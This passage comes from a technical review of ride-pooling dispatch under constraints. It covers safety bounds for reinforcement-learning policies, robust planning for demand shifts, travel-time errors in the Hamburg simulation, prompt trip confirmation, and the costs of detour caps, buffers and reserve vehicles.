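Because this calculation is slow, Hi-CoLA trains a neural network to predict the bound from a policy's parameters. It then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted bound, stopping before the policy moves too far from the old one. In a simulated service with five fixed stops and four flexible ones, the average number of passengers in the worst 5 per cent of hours rose from 57.1 under the old policy to 63.5. The best of four competing methods reached 62.0.

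The bound covers a change of policy only if demand stays the same. The weights leave out the probability of each passenger's arrival because it is the same under both policies and cancels. If demand changes, the arrival probabilities no longer cancel, and the bound still describes the service under the old demand. To correct the weights, the operator would need to know the new arrival probabilities in advance.

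The bound also concerns expected return, so it doesn't limit how many passengers have long detours. The same formula could bound compliance if the return were defined as the share of trips that meet a limit, but the result would still apply only to the recorded demand. The formula's confidence level assumes that the operator chose the policy before looking at the data. Hi-CoLA chooses policies using a network trained on bounds from the same records, so an operator should recalculate the bound on new runs before relying on it.

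### Planning for a range of demand

Robust methods address changed demand directly. Kang and colleagues describe robust Markov decision processes as optimising for the worst case within a set of possible dynamics. A robust CMDP also applies this approach to the budget, so the policy must satisfy

E[total cost] ≤ d for every demand model in the set

If the set includes every peak share from 20 to 60 per cent, the policy can break caps on at most 1% / 0.60, or about 1.67 per cent, of peak trips while keeping violations to 1 per cent overall. On a day with the usual 20 per cent peak share, the overall violation rate is then at most about 0.33 per cent. This protection means the policy refuses more passengers on ordinary days.

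The set must also allow for worse conditions at peak. If the peak violation rate could be 1.6 times the planned rate, as in the rise from 5 to 8 per cent, the planned rate must be about 1.04 per cent.

The guarantee covers all the demand models in the set but no others. At a peak share of 70 per cent, the policy designed for shares up to 60 per cent would break 1.17 per cent of caps. A wider set covers more shifts in demand but requires a more cautious policy, and if it includes a day on which no policy could meet the budget, the problem has no solution.

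For a fleet of realistic size, training can only approximate the worst case, which weakens the guarantee further. Nguyen and colleagues' robust training for electric taxis protects expected reward but leaves the power limit to the optimiser, so it doesn't solve this problem.

### Dividing a budget into limits at each step

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes enforcing the budget while the policy is in use. The method, Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), checks each action's estimated cost against

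(remaining budget / remaining steps) × g

The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the action's cost exceeds this threshold, CPSS replaces it with a safer one.

For dispatch, the cost could be an assignment's estimated chance of breaking a detour cap. With a budget of 1,000 violations over 100,000 assignments and g equal to 1, the threshold starts at 1 per cent. CPSS would block rider C, who has a 2 per cent chance of making A late, and allow a rider with a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. If 800 violations had occurred by the halfway point, the threshold would fall to 200/50,000, or 0.4 per cent, and CPSS would block both riders. If g were then halved because requests surged, the threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent.

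If every action's actual cost stays within its threshold, each step uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget, so the total can't exceed the budget. Unlike an average that a policy learned in training, this limit holds for any mix of trips, and therefore under any demand shift, provided that the estimated costs are correct and a sufficiently safe alternative always exists.

Dispatch can break both conditions. Refusing C is a safe alternative before pickup, but a vehicle already in a dead end has none. The cost estimates may also be based on the old demand. If the true risk of an assignment has risen from 0.5 to 5 per cent because the area is busier, CPSS may still allow it based on the outdated figure. In the example above, correct estimates would have kept expected violations to at most 500 by the halfway point, so 800 would suggest that the estimates were too low, but tightening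 the threshold then wouldn't undo those violations.

Equal shares also work better when each decision uses a little of the limit than when a single decision uses a lot, as is common in pooling. If A has 10 minutes of allowed detour and the dispatcher expects to make five more decisions about the route, each decision gets 2 minutes. CPSS would refuse to add B, which would take 7 minutes, even though A would still arrive within the cap.

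Tomashevskiy tested CPSS on four simulated driving tasks, not on dispatch. Averaged over all tasks and traffic conditions, CPSS reduced the learned policy's collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. Averaged across tasks, the published rates with CPSS rose more than sixfold, from 0.15 per cent with unchanged traffic to 1.0 per cent with the most changeable traffic. The guarantee doesn't exclude collisions because the cost measures how close the car comes to other vehicles or the edge of the road, which is only a proxy for collisions.

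The published data also appear to contain errors. For the policy without CPSS in the traffic-merging task, three of the collision rates are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254. The minimum distances for the same conditions are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41, with identical standard deviations. Two unrelated measurements are very unlikely to share the same leading digits in all three conditions, so the reported reduction in collisions needs checking before anyone relies on it.

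## When travel times are wrong or promises conflict

Masks and optimisers can enforce limits even when demand is unlike anything in the policy's training data. But checking a time limit requires correct travel times, and no check can help once every remaining action breaks a limit.

### A valid plan in slow traffic

With B on board, rider A's planned ride takes 27 minutes. That is within the cap of 30, so the dispatcher allows it. If traffic then slows the whole trip by 15 per cent, the ride takes

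27 × 1.15 ≈ 31 minutes

and breaks the cap, even though the check worked as designed. Any slowdown above 11 per cent would have been enough. Without B, A's 20-minute ride could have absorbed a slowdown of 50 per cent.

The result also depends on which direct ride time the operator uses. If it recalculates A's direct ride in the slower traffic, the time rises to 23 minutes and a cap of 1.5 times the direct ride rises to 34.5 minutes, so A's 31-minute ride complies. But if the app promised A a ride of at most 30 minutes, A is late. If the jam affects only the detour to B, A's direct ride still takes 20 minutes, so recalculating doesn't raise the cap.

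Checks on seats and charging power don't use travel times, so traffic can't invalidate them.

Many simulations can't reveal this problem. *JointMatch* (2026), a learned method for matching riders to vehicles, calculates travel times from a constant average speed and calls this the standard simulator setting for academic comparisons. The dispatcher and the simulated vehicles then use the same times, so every planned arrival is correct. Planning with travel times that vary over the day, rather than with averages, cut total cost by 21 per cent in *Dynamic Pickup-and-Delivery for Collaborative Platforms with Time-Dependent Travel and Crowdshipping* (2024), a study of parcel delivery.

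### The Hamburg simulation

Hörl and Zwick (2022), in *Traffic Uncertainty in On-Demand High-Capacity Ride-Pooling*, tested what happens when a dispatcher plans with the wrong travel times. They used 24,032 past requests to MOIA in Hamburg, sampled from four weekend days and combined into a single day. Their dispatcher follows the method of Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017). Like FlexiPool, it uses an integer program to assign groups of requests to vehicles, here every 30 seconds, but it has no learned component. The failures therefore come from the check and would also affect a learned policy that relied on it.

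When travel times rise, a vehicle may no longer be able to reach a waiting rider in time, and the dispatcher cancels a trip it has already accepted. Hörl and Zwick call this a late rejection. The problem is worse for riders on board. If no order of drop-offs meets their deadlines, the original method finds no valid route and has no rule for what the vehicle should do, although there are people in it. They tested three remedies:

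- **Remedy A** sends such a vehicle to drop off its riders as quickly as possible. It accepts no new riders until it has finished or can meet the deadlines again.
- **Remedy B** replaces a missed drop-off deadline with the arrival time now expected on the current route. The vehicle can then collect new riders, provided that they don't delay anyone on board beyond that time.
- **Remedy C** adds the same rule for pickups, so slow traffic is no longer a reason to cancel an accepted trip. The rider can still switch to another vehicle that can meet the original pickup time.

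In one set of tests, 200 vehicles drove at constant speeds while the dispatcher's travel-time estimates ranged from 40 per cent too low to 20 per cent too high. With correct estimates, the dispatcher rejected about 22 per cent of requests. Estimates that were too high increased rejections, because the dispatcher turned away riders it could have served. Estimates that were too low reduced total rejections, but with remedy A almost all the remaining rejections were late.

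Remedy B prevented nearly all late rejections when travel-time estimates were 10 per cent too low, an error that would turn A's planned 27 minutes into 30. It had little effect when the estimates were 40 per cent too low, which would turn 27 minutes into 45. Remedy C worked even then, but some delays exceeded five minutes. None of the remedies changed the total number of rejections much, and they mainly determined whether riders lost their trip or arrived late.

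Hörl and Zwick report delays beyond the latest arrival time, but not how often trips exceeded the limits on waiting or travel time. When travel-time estimates were 40 per cent too low, the average delay was about 20 seconds and a tenth of trips were more than two minutes late, so at least 10 per cent broke the arrival limit.

The effects were much smaller with realistic traffic. The 300 vehicles drove at speeds taken from GPS data and updated every hour, while the dispatcher reused its travel times for 15 minutes, one hour or two hours. It rejected about 32 per cent of requests in every case. Older travel times led to more late rejections, which remedy C reduced. The average delay stayed below one second. If that average counts on-time arrivals as zero, fewer than one rider in 60 can have been a minute or more late, and fewer than one in 600 ten minutes or more.

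This is good evidence that ordinary daily changes in traffic need not cause many violations. The tests did not include accidents or sudden closures, which Hörl and Zwick leave to future work. They also say the system did not seem to be at its capacity limit, which is surprising because it rejected almost a third of requests.

### How a confirmation can create a dead end

The original Hamburg method works when travel times are constant because taking an allowed action now always leaves an allowed action later, which is to keep following the current route, as in FlexiPool. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. The guarantee fails when travel times vary because the current route can become invalid.

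Accepting a request can also destroy recursive feasibility, even when travel times are correct. Suppose an operator has one van and takes advance bookings. At 7:00, passenger E books a trip from the north of the city to the station, with pickup no earlier than 9:00 and arrival by 9:30. Passenger F then books a trip from the south to the station with the same time limits. Each trip takes 25 minutes, and driving between the two pickup points takes 40. If the operator checks only that the van is free at 9:00 and confirms both trips, then two hours before the first pickup there is already no schedule that gets both passengers to the station on time.

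The operator is allowed to refuse F's trip before confirming it, but refusing it afterwards breaks a promise. A dispatcher's recursive feasibility therefore depends partly on when it confirms trips. Confirming only at the last moment leaves it more options, but passengers then can't plan their day.

### Prompt confirmation with a plan for every trip

Sivagnanam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem with Prompt Confirmation of Advance Requests*, designed a dispatcher for microtransit, a public service that runs small buses on request. It accepts a trip only if it has a plan that also serves every trip it has already accepted. When a request arrives, the dispatcher

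1. tries inserting the pickup and drop-off at every position in every vehicle's current route, without reordering the other stops;
2. discards insertions that break a time window or exceed the number of seats;
3. accepts the request with the best remaining plan or rejects it, and tells the passenger;
4. keeps improving the routes until the next request arrives.

The last step is simulated annealing, a search method that makes random changes and sometimes keeps a worse plan to find a better one later. For example, it may swap two riders between vehicles or move a stop within a route. It undoes any change that makes a plan invalid, so it can stop at any moment and still have a plan for every accepted trip.

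Reinforcement learning helps choose among valid plans. The number of accepted trips is fixed between requests, so it can't be used to compare plans. Sivagnanam and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate how many future requests a plan will allow the service to accept. Its inputs describe how much idle time the vehicles have, and when and where they are free. For example, two plans might serve the same riders, but one leaves a van free for 40 minutes at noon while the other leaves two 20-minute gaps. If midday requests are usually long trips, the network should rate the first plan higher. If its estimate is wrong, the service may have to reject more people later, but it still has a plan for everyone it has accepted.

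The tests covered five simulated days, using data from a mid-size American city. There were 616 requests for four eight-seat vehicles, made on average two hours before the desired pickup. The dispatcher answered in about 0.2 seconds and rejected around 1 per cent of requests, or about six in total. Google's OR-Tools was slightly faster but rejected more. A method that solved a larger optimisation problem after each request took 50 seconds on average and also rejected more. Giving the annealing step less time increased rejections, so the improvements it made between requests helped.

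The promise to accepted passengers depends on accurate travel times. Sivagnanam and colleagues allow any travel-time model, but their tests used times calculated from a road map, without errors. If a road closure invalidates the current plan, the annealing step has no valid plan to start from. The time windows limit when passengers arrive but not how long they spend on board, so an operator that caps detours would have to add a check for them.

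### Where the pressure goes in a surge

If travel times are correct and every accepted trip has a valid plan, detour caps can hold throughout a surge, but the extra demand still affects service. A's vehicle may have an empty seat but too little slack to collect C, so the seat stays empty and C waits for another vehicle or gets no ride.

Laupichler and colleagues tested how much added trip time pooling needs to allow, using 25,000 vehicles in simulations of Karlsruhe and Los Angeles. Under their strictest cap, an accepted 20-minute trip could grow by only 2 minutes. Looser caps increased the share of travellers who chose pooling and the number of riders per vehicle. They also shortened waits, because more nearby vehicles could take a new rider. Detours became only slightly longer. The gains levelled off near the setting the researchers chose, which lets a 20-minute trip grow by up to 18 minutes.

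A strict limit on waiting can make the average wait longer. When the dispatcher could not delay any promised pickup, average waits rose because it had to reject too many ways of adding new riders.

In the same study, with 50,000 vehicles, the average wait was 4 minutes in Karlsruhe and almost 12 in Stuttgart, where there were 42 per cent more requests and trips were longer. In Karlsruhe, 41 per cent of travellers chose pooling, compared with 33 per cent in Stuttgart. The caps still protected people who had accepted a ride, but the offers in Stuttgart were worse, and more travellers there drove, walked or took public transport.

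An operator that doesn't want to refuse anyone needs more vehicles. In *To Wait or to Cruise*, a study from the Technical University of Berlin and MOIA, Lu and Kühnel (2024) calculated how many by simulating about 8,000 trips a day in each of three places: the Bavarian town of Kelheim, part of Manhattan, and the sparsely populated Vulkaneifel district in western Germany. The strictest setting allowed a wait of up to 5 minutes and a ride of up to 1.5 times the direct time plus 5 minutes. They then raised one of the two 5-minute allowances to 15 minutes.

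| Area | Vehicles needed, both allowances 5 min | Waiting allowance 15 min | Ride allowance 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelheim | 92 | 70 | 79 |
| Manhattan | 101 | 82 | 92 |
| Vulkaneifel | 248 | 160 | 231 |

In all three areas, allowing longer waits reduced the number of vehicles needed more than allowing longer rides did, especially in the Vulkaneifel, where the nearest vehicle may be far away. Tightening the ride allowance from 15 minutes to 5 required 16 per cent more vehicles in Kelheim, 10 per cent more in Manhattan and 7 per cent more in the Vulkaneifel.

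Lu and Kühnel chose the smallest fleet that kept 95 per cent of waits within the limit, so up to one rider in 20 could wait longer. Meeting the limit for everyone would probably take even more vehicles.

The study also shows why occupancy is a poor measure of efficiency. Allowing long rides but only short waits put more passengers in each vehicle at peak times than the opposite setting did, but in Kelheim it required 79 vehicles instead of 70. Occupancy also rises when detours keep passengers on board longer. Laarabi, Needell and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in a simulation of the San Francisco Bay Area. As the service promoted pooling more strictly, detours left fewer feasible matches, and occupancy fell.

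### The price of a strict detour cap

*Tackling the Problem of Ride-Time Volatility in Demand Responsive Transport* (Connors, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) compared capping each ride at 1.5 times the direct ride time with giving passengers' time more weight in route planning. The study simulated a minibus service to a railway station over 20 days, with 50 of the service's 100 users travelling each day. All three versions below planned routes for the same requests.

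| Planning rule | Users with at least one ride of 1.5 times direct or longer | Vehicle time per day | Average occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger time counts the same as vehicle time | 25% | 352 min | 4.8 |
| Passenger time counts double | 7% | 399 min | 4.0 |
| Cap of 1.5, passenger time not counted | 0% | 391 min | 4.3 |

The cap increased vehicle time by 11 per cent compared with equal weights. Doubling the weight on passenger time increased it slightly more and still left some users with long rides. The hard limit clearly worked better than the penalty here, at least with constant travel times.

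The version with the cap gave no value to passengers' time, so nothing in it favored shortening a ride that was already within the limit, and regular users experienced almost the full range of permitted ride times. Connors and colleagues recommend combining a cap with a weight on passenger time.

### Buffers, chance constraints, refusals and reserve vehicles

Operators can protect promises against slow traffic and surges in several ways.

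| Safeguard | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer in planned travel times | Trips with delays smaller than the buffer | Trips with larger delays | Refusing riders who would usually have fitted |
| Chance constraint | A chosen share of arrivals, if the model of delays is right | The remaining arrivals, and delays missing from the model | Longer routes and harder planning |
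| Refusal before confirmation | Trips already accepted, if travel times are right | The person refused | Lost trips and revenue |
| Reserve vehicles | Riders still waiting for pickup | Most riders already in a late vehicle | Vehicles that often stand idle |

To protect A against a 15 per cent slowdown, the dispatcher can add 15 per cent to every estimated time. A's planned ride may then last at most 30/1.15, or about 26 minutes, so the dispatcher refuses to add B. The buffer uses up almost 4 of A's 10 minutes of slack, even on days without congestion. In the Hamburg tests, similar caution across a whole fleet led to more rejections when travel times were overestimated.

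An operator can also add a buffer to the promised pickup time. Lu and Kühnel suggest allowing pickups to be 2 or 3 minutes later than first announced. Their method enforces the ride limit through a latest arrival time, so with a 3-minute buffer, a rider picked up at the announced time could spend 33 minutes on board under a 30-minute limit.

A chance constraint adjusts the buffer to the uncertainty of each route. Hewa Pathiranage and Neumann (2026), in *Adaptive Operator Selection in Bilevel Large Neighborhood Search*, use one for shared electric vehicles. They require each pickup and drop-off to meet its deadline with a chosen probability. If delays follow a normal distribution and the vehicle never has to wait for a time window to open, this means

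expected time + z × standard deviation ≤ deadline

where z is about 1.64 for 95 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent. Their model applies this to time windows, not to maximum ride times, but the same calculation works for A. Suppose A's 27 minutes consist of three 9-minute legs, each with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If the legs vary independently, the standard deviation of the whole ride is about 1.6 minutes. The plan meets the 95 per cent requirement, at 29.6 minutes, but not the 99 per cent one, at 30.6.

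Hewa Pathiranage and Neumann assume that legs are independent, which is doubtful in a city where rain or a closed bridge can slow every road at once. If A's three legs always slow down together, the standard deviation is 2.7 minutes and the chance of breaking the cap rises from about 3 to 13 per cent, so the plan fails even the 95 per cent requirement.

In one test problem, four vehicles served 24 requests and had to finish with at least 70 per cent charge. Requiring 99 per cent reliability at each stop raised the combined measure of driving and extra ride time by about 5 per cent, and requiring 99.99 per cent raised it by about 11 per cent. At that level, the basic search method found a plan that served everyone in only four of ten two-hour runs, while a search that adapted its method as it ran found one in nine. Every run succeeded when the minimum final charge was 40 per cent, so the combination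 of limits made planning difficult. The 99 per cent requirement applies to each stop separately, so with 48 pickups and drop-offs it allows about one late stop every two days.

An operator can protect passengers it has already accepted by refusing other requests, but keeping refusals rare can reduce revenue. Schmidt, Golak and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Service Commitments in Traveling Salesman Problems with Stochastic Demand*, modelled a shuttle that takes everyone to the same destination. The operator announces an arrival time, customers accept or decline it, and the operator then confirms only those it can deliver on time. An earlier arrival time attracts more customers but leaves less time to collect them. With 15 potential customers, the arrival time that earned the most revenue let the operator serve about 70 per cent of those who accepted. To serve a larger share, it had to announce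 a later time, which fewer people accepted.

| Share of accepting customers served | Revenue lost compared with the maximum |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 13.9% |
| 95% | 25.6% |
| 99.2% | 49.3% |

The first improvement costs little, but the last few percentage points are expensive. The model assumes that turning away a customer who has accepted costs nothing. Schmidt and colleagues note that repeated refusals could erode customers' trust, in which case the most profitable arrival time would be later than the one their model calculates.

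Reserve vehicles reduce the need for refusals, and they make remedy C more useful, because a waiting rider can switch vehicles only if another one is free nearby. They can also help some passengers already on board. If the dispatcher notices the 15 per cent slowdown before A's vehicle turns off towards B, it can send a reserve vehicle to collect B, and A rides directly to the destination in 23 minutes. Once A's vehicle has made the detour, a reserve vehicle can't recover the lost time.
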